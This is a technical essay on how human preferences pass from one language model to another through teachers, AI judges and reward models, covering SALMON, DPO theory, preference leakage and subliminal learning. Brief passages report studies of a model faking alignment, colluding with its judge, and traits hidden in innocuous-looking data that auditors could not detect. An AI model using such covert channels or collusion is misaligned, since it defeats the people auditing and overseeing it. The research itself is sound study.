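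The introduction to *SALMON* describes the six demonstrations as manually crafted, but according to an appendix, the sixth came directly from FastChat, the software project behind Vicuna. In it, a user asks for ideas for a ten-year-old's birthday and receives a friendly opening, a numbered list and a cheerful close. Sun and colleagues do not say who wrote the answer. They found that, with this example and the newer base model, they no longer needed the separate training stage that had made Dromedary more talkative.

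The number of new labels shows how much human labeling a project's developers had to collect, and SALMON needed extremely little. The total number of human comparisons in the training data, including reused ones, shows how much the method depended on raters. Many teams could download Anthropic's comparisons and truthfully report that they collected none, but all their models would depend on the same crowdworkers.

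Reusing human feedback also carries over old preferences. Bai and colleagues suspected that Anthropic's human harmlessness comparisons had led their earlier reward models to reward evasive answers. Those comparisons are part of the public collection that Sun and colleagues used in SALMON.

### How much did the human comparisons contribute?

The most direct test would be to retrain SALMON's reward model without the 320,000 human pairs. Sun and colleagues do not report doing this, but in their appendix they compare several judges and reward models on Anthropic's human-labelled test pairs.

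| Judge or reward model | Helpful pairs | Harmless pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised checkpoint as judge, better of two prompts | 68.4% | 54.3% |
| Reward model trained on the human pairs only | 71.8% | 70.3% |
| After SALMON training, helpfulness principles | 72.1% | 64.1% |
| After SALMON training, harmlessness principles | 59.2% | 71.2% |

On the harmless pairs, the checkpoint did little better than chance, while the reward model reached 70.3% before training on any of the checkpoint's labels. SALMON training then added less than a point. So most of the finished reward model's agreement with people about harmlessness probably came from the human comparisons. On the helpful pairs, the checkpoint scored within four points of the reward models, so human data can account for less of their agreement with people. Constitutional AI had the opposite split, with human labels for helpfulness and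 machine labels for harmlessness.

The checkpoint may have been able to recognise harm despite its poor score. On the multiple-choice test mentioned above, base LLaMA-2-70b picked the harmless answer 91% of the time, before any SELF-ALIGN training. Anthropic's researchers wrote that test, whereas crowdworkers labelled the harmless pairs in the table. If those crowdworkers often preferred evasive answers, a sensible judge could often disagree with them. The reward model also had an advantage because it was trained on choices from the same collection.

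SALMON training introduced a new fault. The reward model trained only on human pairs was right on 56.3% of the pairs with the boastful sentence, but its accuracy fell to the 17.3% reported above after SALMON training with helpfulness principles. The checkpoint that judged responses to supply the new labels got at most 20.0% of these pairs right. Its bias toward self-praise thus seems to have passed to the reward model and remained there until the researchers wrote a principle to suppress it.

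The MT-Bench scores put a rough limit on how much the human comparisons could have helped the assistant. Before reinforcement learning, Dromedary-2 had learned from no human comparisons, except any that may have influenced the borrowed birthday example, and it scored 6.91, about the same as LLaMA-2-Chat's 6.88. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 7.37. The human comparisons could have contributed only to this gain, and the principles, the checkpoint's labels and a reward for length may also have contributed.

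Sun and colleagues added the reward for length because their judge, having had no RLHF, sometimes failed to identify the more helpful answer. They had noticed that users and RLHF-trained assistants tend to prefer longer answers. For general questions, they therefore added a bonus of

$$5 \times \frac{\text{tokens in the answer}}{1024}$$

For reasoning questions, they subtracted points for length instead. If the hedged cannonball answer has 120 tokens and the blunt one has 5, the length bonus gives the hedged answer an extra 0.56 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters would choose an answer with that lead 64% of the time. The researchers wrote the bonus into the reward by hand after observing that people and preference-trained models favored longer answers. In an audit, it belongs with the written principles, even though it came from those observed preferences.

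*SALMON* offers good evidence that a developer can change what a reward model rewards without paying for new comparisons. It doesn't show that AI feedback can fully replace RLHF, because the experiment never removed the human feedback. SELF-ALIGN comes closer to showing that a useful assistant can be trained without human comparisons, but it uses no reinforcement learning and its assistant fell short of ChatGPT.

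| Method | Direct | Secondhand | Principles and examples | What the headline counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness | An RLHF model wrote the revisions and helpful answers, and labelled harmlessness in one version | 16 principles for revision, 16 for comparison, and worked examples for both | Human labels for harm: none |
| SELF-ALIGN | None found | None found in the main data; 910 adapted Vicuna pairs of unclear origin | 195 seed prompts, 16 principles, 5 examples | Lines of human annotation: fewer than 300 |
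| SALMON | 160,000 Anthropic comparisons and 160,000 pairs based on Reddit votes | None found in the main data; one example from FastChat with no named writer | 31 principles, 6 examples, and a reward for length | Newly collected preference labels: none |

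## What theory says is passed on

We can't tell what a student can learn from a pipeline by counting the human comparisons that went into it. But for each route (teacher, judge or reward model), we can work out what a student would learn with unlimited data and perfect training. Real students fall short of this in partly predictable ways.

### The reward hidden in a teacher's answers

In RLHF, the developer maximises the average reward $r(x,y)$ for answers $y$ to prompts $x$, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{start}}$. Rafailov and colleagues give the best possible model, here called $\pi_T$ because it will become a teacher:

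$$\pi_T(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. It depends on the prompt but not on the answer.

To see why nothing does better, solve this equation for $r$ and put the result into the quantity the developer is maximising. For any model $\pi$, that quantity becomes

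$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_T)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_T)$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_T)$ over answers written by $\pi$. It measures how far apart two distributions are. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they match, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi_T$.

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write the hedged cannonball answer, A, and the blunt one, B. A scores 1, B scores 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of A by $e^{2}$, or 7.39, so the teacher writes A 88.1% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters would choose A over B only 73.1% of the time given the same reward gap, so the teacher hedges more often than its raters would prefer the hedged answer. With $\beta = 1$ the two figures would match, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the teacher would write A more than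 99.99% of the time.

A student that imitates the teacher adjusts its own probabilities, $\pi_S(y \mid x)$, to make the teacher's answers as likely as possible. With unlimited answers, it does best by copying the teacher's probabilities exactly, so it also writes A 88.1% of the time. Anyone who has the teacher's starting model can then recover the reward from the student:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_S(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x)$$

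For A, the left side is $0.5 \times \ln(0.881/0.5)$, or 0.28. For B, it is −0.72. The gap is 1, the same as in the original reward, even though the student was trained without rankings or scores. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt, as $\beta \log Z(x)$ does, changes neither the preference probabilities nor the best model.

*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result without assuming that the demonstrations came from an RLHF model. It shows that ordinary imitation is a special case of a method for inferring rewards from behaviour, so the student also learns an implicit reward for each token. But that reward reflects everything about the demonstrator's writing, including habits that no rater judged.

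The same problem arises when the student and the teacher start from different models, as Alpaca and text-davinci-003 did. If $\pi_{\text{own}}$ is the student's own starting model, comparing the student with it gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_S}{\pi_{\text{own}}} = r - \beta \log Z + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}}{\pi_{\text{own}}}$$

The last term contains every difference between the two starting models. Suppose the raters were indifferent, and the teacher's starting model wrote A 80% of the time while the student's wrote it 50% of the time. The student would then appear to have learned a reward gap of 0.69 in favour of hedging, all of it from the difference between the starting models.

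An experiment with mathematics problems shows that these components can be separated. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used the log-ratio between a small model after reinforcement learning and the same model before it as a reward for a larger student. The student began at 56.7% on a competition test, above the small teacher's 51.3%. Imitating the teacher lowered the student's score to roughly 50%, while training on the log-ratio raised it to 63.1%. The teacher's original rewards came from automatic checks of the answers, so the experiment involved no human preferences. Still, it suggests that a student can learn what reinforcement learning changed in a teacher without also copying the teacher's weaknesses.

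To do the same for human preferences, a researcher would need the teacher from before its preference training, and companies seldom release that version. Feng and colleagues also point out that a researcher with both versions still couldn't determine $\beta$. A reward gap of 1 with $\beta = 0.5$ produces the same teacher as a gap of 2 with $\beta = 1$, so the researcher could recover the reward only up to an unknown scale.

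### What a judge's labels reveal

Suppose a judge has its own reward, $r_J$, and chooses A over B with probability $\sigma(r_J(x,A) - r_J(x,B))$. If a developer asks for many verdicts on the same pair and a share $p$ of them favour A, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is $\ln \frac{p}{1-p}$, as with a soft label in Constitutional AI. For example, if 731 verdicts in 1,000 favour A, the fitted gap is 1. With enough sampled labels, the developer recovers the judge's reward, again up to a constant for each prompt.

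The reward recovered from a judge's labels matches the raters' reward only as far as the judge learned it. For one pair of answers, the judge's gap is $g_J = g_H + e$, where $g_H$ is the raters' gap and $e$ is everything else. Suppose the raters' gap is 1 in favour of the hedged answer, A, but the judge learned only 0.6 of it. The judge adds another 0.8 because A is more detailed and the judge's prompt asks for detail. Its total gap is then 1.4, so $e$ is 0.4, and it chooses A about 80% of the time. A base model that favoured A by 1.4 entirely because of its pretraining text would produce the same labels. More labels on that pair would measure the 1.4 more precisely, but they wouldn't show how much of it came from each source.

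Labels contain less information when a judge is set to return its most probable verdict every time, as some developers do. A judge that favors answer A over answer B then chooses A on every run, whether the gap between their scores is 0.1 or 5. A model fitted to these labels gets only the ordering from the judge, and the size of its fitted gap depends on when the developer stops training. Verdicts on other pairs can help a little. For example, a judge that prefers a hedged answer with a small error to a blunt one with none evidently gives hedging more weight than that error. Soft labels, which record the judge's probability of choosing each answer, avoid much of the problem.

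A judge also can't teach a student to prefer answers that aren't among those it judges. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) illustrated this in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* by simulating a choice among 100 possible answers. A strong teacher's answers ranked around the 80th percentile and a weak student's around the 40th. One copy of the student imitated 500,000 of the teacher's answers. Another learned from 500,000 pairs of the student's own answers, labelled according to the true reward. The first copy earned a higher average reward because the labelled pairs contained hardly any good answers to reinforce.

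### How far a reward model can move a student

When a developer uses a borrowed reward model for reinforcement learning, the ideal result follows the formula for $\pi_T$, with the student's own starting model in place of the teacher's. If $\beta$ is small enough, the student can end up very far from that starting model. Best-of-n selection, where the developer keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers, limits this distance more firmly.

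Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that if $\pi^{(n)}$ is the distribution of the selected answers,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}) \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The result is in nats, units of information based on natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The limit is 0.64 nats for $n = 4$ and 1.84 nats for the 16 answers that Cui and colleagues sampled when they tested UltraRM. A student that imitates the selected answers perfectly moves just as far.

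Earlier papers had treated this expression as the exact distance, but Beirami and colleagues showed that it can be a large overestimate. If the student is initially equally likely to give either cannonball answer, the hedged answer is missing from a set of four samples one time in 16. Selection therefore raises the hedged answer's share from 50% to 93.75%, a shift of 0.46 nats. With only two equally likely answers, the shift cannot exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69, however many samples the developer draws.

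Beirami and colleagues' formula for the distribution of selected answers depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers, so best-of-n discards the size of the gaps between their scores, as Magpie's selection rule did. They also prove that the reward model scores a selected answer above an ordinary one at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, or 80% for $n = 4$.

The limit applies to one round of selection among the student's own answers. More rounds can move the student further, and so can selecting from another model's answers, as in Magpie. The size of the shift also does not depend on human influence. A reward model that ranked answers by an arbitrary rule could move the student as far as one trained on a million human choices.

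### Losses along a chain and gains from voting

In a longer chain of models, human preferences can be lost at more points. Suppose human raters train a judge, the judge's labels train a reward model, and the reward model trains a student. Suppose also that, in choices between two answers, the judge agrees with the raters 80% of the time, each later model agrees with the one before it 80% of the time, and each model's errors are independent of earlier errors.

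The reward model agrees with the raters when both links are right or both are wrong, which gives $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$. For the student, the figure is $0.68 \times 0.8 + 0.32 \times 0.2$, or 61%. If $a$ is the agreement at each link and $k$ is the number of links, agreement with the raters is

$$\frac{1 + (2a-1)^k}{2}$$

After ten links it would be 50.3%, barely better than a coin toss.

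Real errors are seldom independent. If two links each have 80% agreement, the second model's agreement with the raters could be anywhere from 60% to 100%. It reaches 100% if the second model reverses only the choices the first got wrong. A strong reward model might agree with the raters more often than it would if errors were independent, since its pretraining can help it recognise some of a judge's mistakes. Developers can also add new human labels partway along a chain, as Liu and colleagues did for Skywork-Reward-V2.

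Combining several people's judgments has the opposite effect. Suppose each of three raters independently matches the majority view of a large population 75% of the time. A vote among them matches it when all three do, or when exactly two do:

$$0.75^3 + 3 \times 0.75^2 \times 0.25 = 0.84$$

With 11 such raters, the figure is 97%. A model fitted to many labels gets a similar benefit, even if only one person labelled each pair, because it pools different people's choices on similar pairs. It can therefore predict the majority view more reliably than any single rater. A student taught by such a model may learn the raters' shared opinion more accurately than it would from a few new annotators.

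Pooling ratings removes only the errors on which raters differ. If the raters all followed an instruction to reward humility, the vote would still reflect that instruction. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as often "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as the reverse. Taking a vote among three verdicts from one judge reduces the randomness in its answers, but any bias that affects all three verdicts remains.

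Pooling raters' choices can also erase real disagreement. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) note in a footnote to *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the Bradley–Terry model isn't a reasonable assumption when developers combine data from many raters. If half the raters favour hedging by a gap of 2 and half oppose it by the same amount, their combined choices split evenly and the fitted gap is zero. The student would learn that hedging makes no difference, even though every rater had a preference.

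### A ceiling on what can pass through

Information theory sets a general limit on every route. Let $H$ be the human choices, $T$ the teacher trained on them, $D$ the teacher's answers and $S$ the student. Let $I(U;V)$ be the mutual information between $U$ and $V$, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If the student can learn about the human choices only through the teacher's answers, then

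$$I(H;S) \le I(H;D) \le I(H;T)$$

This is the data-processing inequality, which also holds when a judge's labels or a reward model's scores replace $D$. Swamy and colleagues apply it to ordinary RLHF, where fitting a reward model to preference data can only lose information and sampling new answers can't create any.

The limit can be surprisingly low. Four answers can be ranked in 24 orders, so recording one ranking takes 4.6 bits. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 orders, which takes 18.5 bits. Ignoring ties, and even with nine answers to every prompt, the rankings that Ouyang and colleagues collected for 33,207 prompts contain at most about 77 kilobytes of information, given the prompts and answers. No chain of students, however long, could learn more than that about the contractors' choices.

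Even a single bit of information, such as whether to hedge, could change a model's answer to almost every question. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) treats feedback as a channel of limited capacity, with the rater's cognition as the usual bottleneck. On that view, much of what people value never reaches the preference data, so adding more models later in the process can't recover it.

The inequality rules out certain kinds of transfer but doesn't measure how much takes place. For example, a student trained only on a teacher's code could learn far less than the inequality allows. The inequality's condition can also fail. If LLaMA's pretraining text included replies from ChatGPT, a student built on LLaMA could have learned something about ChatGPT's raters without using Alpaca's data.

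The inequality also does not show whether a judge would have had the same preference without its raters' labels. In the earlier example, the judge favoured the hedged answer by 1.4, and 0.6 of that came from its raters. Without their labels, it would still have favoured that answer by 0.8 and chosen it 69% of the time. A student trained on the judge's verdicts could therefore agree with the raters on most such pairs even though less than half of its preference came from them.

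### Shared ancestry and correlated errors

Two models that learned from the same human comparisons may have learned the same mistakes. Suppose two judges' rewards differ from the ideal reward by $c + u_1$ and $c + u_2$, where $c$ is an error inherited from a common source and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are each judge's own errors. If $c$, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are independent, the covariance of the judges' total errors is the variance of $c$. Judges that inherited more of their error will therefore be wrong together more often.

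Suppose each judge is wrong about 20% of pairs. If their errors are independent, two judges are both wrong about the same pair 4% of the time. Suppose instead that a shared source makes every judge wrong on the same 10% of pairs, and errors on the rest are independent. Two judges are then both wrong 11% of the time. Adding judges with independent errors would eventually bring a majority vote close to perfect accuracy, but with the shared source, the vote could not exceed 90% accuracy with any number of judges.

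The same arithmetic applies to safety methods in general. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1, where harm requires all ten to fail at once. The risk is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but if they are perfectly correlated it is one in ten, the same as with a single safeguard.

Dung and Mai examined whether seven alignment methods might fail under each of seven conditions. They judged both RLHF and RLAIF vulnerable to five of them. In one of the five, the model only pretends to share its trainers' goals, and in another, checking an answer is about as hard as producing one. They judged that RLAIF has one further weakness, because the model in training might collude with its judge. They attributed most of the overlap to a shared pipeline of pretraining, demonstrations and preference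 training.

They called this analysis exploratory and did not measure how often the methods fail together. They also compared types of method rather than models that share a set of raters. Still, replacing human raters with a preference-trained judge leaves that pipeline in place and may add a common source of labels. Errors are likely to overlap most when one model fills two roles, as GPT-4 did when it labelled Zephyr's training data and graded the trained model.

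### Where real training departs from the ideal

Real students learn from finite data. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give a guarantee for imitation from $n$ demonstrations. If the student could in principle match the teacher exactly, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D_H^2(\pi_S, \pi_T) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

$D_H^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how much two distributions differ, and it runs from 0 to 2. $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models the student could become, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With a million candidates, $\delta = 0.05$ and Alpaca's 52,000 examples, the limit is about 0.00065. On the cannonball prompt, a difference of that size would mean the student hedged 86.4% of the time instead of 88.1%.

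But if we count every possible setting of Alpaca's seven billion weights at 16 bits each, the limit on the distance is about three million, which guarantees nothing because the distance can't exceed 2. Neural networks usually learn far more efficiently than this count suggests, so Alpaca may have copied its teacher quite well, but the theorem doesn't show that it did.

The kind of data also matters. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) distinguishes learning from a teacher's probabilities for each token from learning from its written answers, and notes that many commercial services don't reveal the probabilities. A student with access to them could read the 88.1% directly. A student with only 100 sampled answers would estimate it with a standard error of about three percentage points, so the inferred reward gap could be anywhere from roughly 0.9 to 1.2. Alpaca's developers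 typically had one answer for each prompt, so the student had to generalise from similar prompts.

The student's base model also affects what it can learn. Foster and colleagues' guarantee requires that the student can represent the teacher, and a small model may be unable to represent a much larger one. When Sharma and colleagues trained Llama 7B and Mistral 7B on GPT-4's preferences, using answers from either model, the choice of student made far more difference than the choice of answers. Llama won 45.0% of its test comparisons when trained on its own answers and 47.6% when trained on Mistral's. Mistral won 68.5% when trained on Llama's answers and 71.1% when trained on its own.

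Finally, optimisation is imperfect. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF with a separate reward model and DPO reach the same solution if training finds the exact optimum and both methods can represent the same rewards. They report that RLHF with a separate reward model often does better in practice. The explanation they favour is that recognising a good answer is simpler than writing one on many tasks, so a reward model is easier to learn from the same data. Training through a reward model can therefore produce a better final model even if some information is lost in that step.

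Imitation can also fall short of the ideal in practice. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) reports that a student image generator, trained on samples from a teacher that had been trained with reinforcement learning, stopped improving well below the teacher's reward. A teacher may also have stopped short of its own optimum or exploited faults in its reward model. Its log-ratio to the starting model would then reflect the behaviour that training reinforced, which may not be what the raters wanted.

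## Experiments that trace preferences from one model to the next

Since 2024, several groups have measured how much a student model picks up from another model. They usually vary the model that writes or labels the answers and keep the prompts and the student the same. In these experiments, preferences pass from one model to another, but much more through some routes than others.

### Students that share their teacher's tastes

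In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) had LLaMA2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B answer the 52,000 Alpaca prompts. They then trained LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-13B and Mixtral on each set of answers. Nobody had chosen the prompts to bring out a particular trait.

To test whether the students' preferences had changed, the researchers showed each student pairs of answers, and it picked the one it judged better. The table shows the share of pairs on which each student agreed with people, and how far its choices shifted towards answers from its teacher's model family.

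| Student | Wrote its training answers | Agreement with people | Change in points | Shift towards teacher's family, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-7B | 50.4% | −1.5 | +0.8 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Mixtral | 56.5% | +4.6 | +2.3 |
| Mixtral | Mixtral | 68.1% | +0.8 | +1.0 |
| Mixtral | LLaMA2-7B | 57.4% | −9.9 | +4.4 |

After training, all four students chose answers from their teacher's family more often. Students also agreed more with their teachers. The largest increase in agreement, 13.2%, was between Mixtral and a LLaMA2 student trained on its answers.

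Some of that increase could come from better judging, since two judges who are both right more often will also agree more often. But this effect is small. Before the experiment, Mixtral agreed with people about 67% of the time. If LLaMA2-7B's agreement with people rises from 51.9% to 56.5%, and the two models' mistakes are independent, their agreement with each other rises only from 50.6% to 52.2%. So LLaMA2-7B probably learned some of Mixtral's own preferences too. One of these may be a preference for longer answers. After training on Mixtral's answers, LLaMA2-7B chose the longer answer 64.4% of the time, up from either 55% or 61%, because the changes printed in the paper imply two different starting figures.

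The fall in Mixtral's agreement with people is harder to interpret. LLaMA2-7B did hardly better than chance as a judge, so it can't have had many consistent preferences to pass on. Training on a weaker model's answers may simply have made Mixtral a worse judge.

Not every trait moved towards the teacher. Some students became less socially biased on a standard test even though their teacher was more biased than they were. Answers more than doubled in length both when LLaMA2-7B learned from Mixtral and when Mixtral learned from LLaMA2-7B, so the two students can't both have been moving towards their teacher's length. Toxicity rose by at least 8% in five of the six combinations. Shimabucoro and colleagues point to earlier work suggesting that models partly forget their safety training when they learn from ordinary instruction data. A change after imitation is therefore weak evidence of inheritance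 unless it moves the student towards the teacher.

The student's starting point also mattered more than the data. Models trained on their own answers still agreed with their original versions over 80% of the time. Shimabucoro and colleagues concluded that replacing one model's preferences with another's would take more data and longer training.

### Judges that favour their own students

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a tighter design than earlier work. Its student models started as base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, so that earlier post-training wouldn't confuse the results. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and a separate copy of each student was trained on each teacher's answers. The three teachers then judged the students against one another on two public test sets, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval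 2.0.

If one student is simply better, both judges should prefer it. Li and colleagues therefore looked for disagreement between the judges. Let $w_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of teacher $i$, and let $\bar w_i$ be the average of the win rates that the two judges give to that student. The leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{ii}-\bar w_i}{\bar w_i} + \frac{w_{jj}-\bar w_j}{\bar w_j}\right)$$

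Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of its comparisons with Gemini's student when GPT-4o judges, and 40% when Gemini judges. Its average is 50%, so GPT-4o gives its own student 20% more wins than that average. Gemini does the same for its student, so the score is 20%.

The score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral students, which corresponds to a split of roughly 62 to 38, and 27.9% with Qwen students. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, it was close to zero with both kinds of student. This doesn't prove that these two judges were impartial, because the score would also be near zero if they liked the same things and so agreed about each other's students.

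Li and colleagues also varied how closely the judge was related to the teacher: the two were the same model, one had inherited from the other, or they belonged to the same family. They tested these relationships on the Mistral students, with GPT-4o and Gemini as the starting point.

| Relationship | Example | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-4o teaches and judges | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | A student of GPT-4o teaches a new student, and GPT-4o judges | 19.3% |
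| Inheritance, different prompts | As above | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | GPT-4o teaches, GPT-4 Turbo judges | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | GPT-4o teaches, GPT-3.5 Turbo judges | 2.8% |

The inheritance results matter most for tracing a lineage. GPT-4o taught one Mistral model, that model taught another, and GPT-4o still favoured the second almost as much as the first. We would expect a larger drop if each step introduced independent errors. A writing style that appears in nearly every answer is probably copied more reliably than a judgement about a particular pair of answers. Both students were Mistral models, which may have made the copying easier.

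Much of what the judges liked was style and formatting. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to neutralise their style while keeping their meaning, the score for the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutralising the formatting had nearly the same effect. Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions and higher on writing and programming. The judges were poor at recognising their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, compared with a third by chance.

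Leakage also grew steadily with the share of synthetic answers in the training data, and Li and colleagues found no threshold below which it disappeared. The smallest student models in each family showed the most leakage, possibly because they learn recurring surface features more readily than anything deeper.

A teacher model may prefer its student's answers because both write in the way that human raters like. To test this, Li and colleagues compared GPT-4's choices with human labels on pairs in which one answer came from a relative of GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. The rate at which GPT-4 picked its relative's answer when people had preferred the other one was 17.8 points higher than the rate of the opposite mistake. Adjusting GPT-4's scores using a separate set of examples cut the difference to 7.3 points. So at least part of GPT-4's preference for its relatives' answers went against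 human judgment. However, the people in this test weren't GPT-4's own raters, and the two groups may have had different tastes.

The same favouritism may appear on public leaderboards. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 judges, than on LMArena, where people vote. With only three models and such a small difference, this could easily be chance.

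### Imitating a model or training on its verdicts

Sharma and colleagues compared the teacher and judge routes in 2024, in the same paper as their simulated choice among 100 answers. They used single-turn prompts from ShareGPT and base models including Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude served as teachers, and GPT-4 and Claude also served as judges.

In the two-step pipeline, the student imitated a teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts. The judge then labelled pairs of answers to the other 90%, and the student trained on these labels with DPO. In the simpler alternative, the student imitated a teacher on all the prompts, with no judging step. Sharma and colleagues tested the students on AlpacaEval, using the same model to grade their answers as had labelled the pairs.

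When GPT-3.5 was the teacher, writing the answers for the first stage of training, preference labels from GPT-4 or Claude raised the win rate by more than 10 points for almost every base model. But students trained only to imitate GPT-4's answers did as well or better. When GPT-4 was both teacher and judge, its labels added little or nothing, and the same was true of Claude. Most of the gain credited to AI feedback came from using a stronger model as judge than as teacher.

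Sharma and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a separate reward model on Mistral 7B. This added at most 3.4 points to the win rate, compared with 14.4 for DPO, though they thought their limited computing budget might explain the difference.

These results suggest that learning from a model's answers and learning from its verdicts can substitute for each other. If a student has already learned GPT-4's way of answering, it has less to learn from GPT-4's verdicts. Dropping an AI judge from a pipeline therefore may not reduce that model's influence, because the model may still write the answers used for training. The two routes also overlapped in the experiment. Each labelled pair contained one answer from the teacher and one from the student, because this had worked better than two from the student. The student was therefore still learning from the teacher's text during the judging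 stage.

Sharma and colleagues warned against concluding that human demonstrations could also replace human comparisons. People may not put much effort into writing hundreds of detailed answers, but still prefer detailed answers when they see them. In that case, comparisons record a preference that the demonstrations lack. A preference-trained teacher has less of this problem because it has already learned to write the way its raters liked. This may partly explain why imitation worked so well in this experiment.

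The swap is weak evidence about the human raters. GPT-4 was more capable than GPT-3.5 in many ways, and OpenAI had used RLHF on both. A student of GPT-4 might do better because its training answers were more often correct, regardless of what the raters preferred.

The 2025 work on leakage also gives a reason to doubt the size of imitation's advantage. Li and colleagues compared three ways of learning from GPT-4o and Gemini:

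| What the student received | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The model's answers, to imitate | 23.6% |
| The model's verdicts on pairs of answers, for DPO | 5.2% |
| Four of the model's answers in the prompt, with no training | −2.7% |

A model was far more likely to favour a student trained to imitate it than one trained on its verdicts. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 graded the students that had been trained to imitate it, so it may have given them credit for sounding like GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues had expected that using one model as both judge and grader would instead favour DPO, and were surprised that imitation still won. Repeating the test with Claude doesn't settle whether this bias explains imitation's win, because Claude also graded its own imitators. An unrelated grader or a panel of people could settle it.

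A leakage score measures how much more a judge favours its own student than another judge does, so it doesn't directly measure how many preferences the student learned. The DPO students had also trained on human-written answers first, which may have limited how closely they could resemble GPT-4o or Gemini. Still, imitation probably conveys style better than verdicts do, because an imitated answer shows the student hundreds of word choices, while a verdict only identifies the better of the answers on offer.

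### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In all these experiments, a reader could see the teacher's manner in the training answers. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported a stranger effect, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers told a teacher model that it loved cats, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed outputs containing anything except numbers and separators, and trained a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats, although the word never appeared in its training data.

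If human preferences could pass between models in this way, an auditor might read every training example and find no trace of them. The effect was consistent for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models trained through OpenAI's commercial service, but much less consistent for open models. Nief and colleagues investigated when it occurs in the open models.

They found that it depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method of fine-tuning. In full fine-tuning, the developer adjusts all of the model's weights. With LoRA, the original weight matrix $W_0$ stays fixed, and training adds a correction made from two much smaller matrices:

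$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ controls the size of the correction. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in full fine-tuning.

Nief and colleagues used 10,000 number sequences for each student and repeated most experiments with six different sets. The effect was weak at high ranks and very low ones, and strongest in between. For Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. A preference for dolphins didn't pass at any rank. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

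The effect also depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. A system prompt is a short text that developers often put before a conversation, such as a line telling the model that it is Qwen. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training at LoRA rank 32 on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in only 12.9% when the test had no system prompt. When Nief and colleagues switched off the LoRA correction at the word "Qwen" and left it on everywhere else, most of the effect went away.

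Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile, unstable way to transmit behaviour. Their evidence is good for the small open models they tested. The effect varied a great deal in those models, and Llama 3.1 didn't show it at all. They can't explain the stronger results from OpenAI's service, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes customers' models.

Two other papers look for the same effect in a judge's output. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that a biased judge can pass a trait to a neutral student through labels alone, although each label records only which of two answers the judge preferred. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used scores instead. Their students, small Llama and Qwen models, wrote lists of numbers or invented words. A judge that the researchers had made to favor one animal scored eight attempts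 at each prompt, and training made the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

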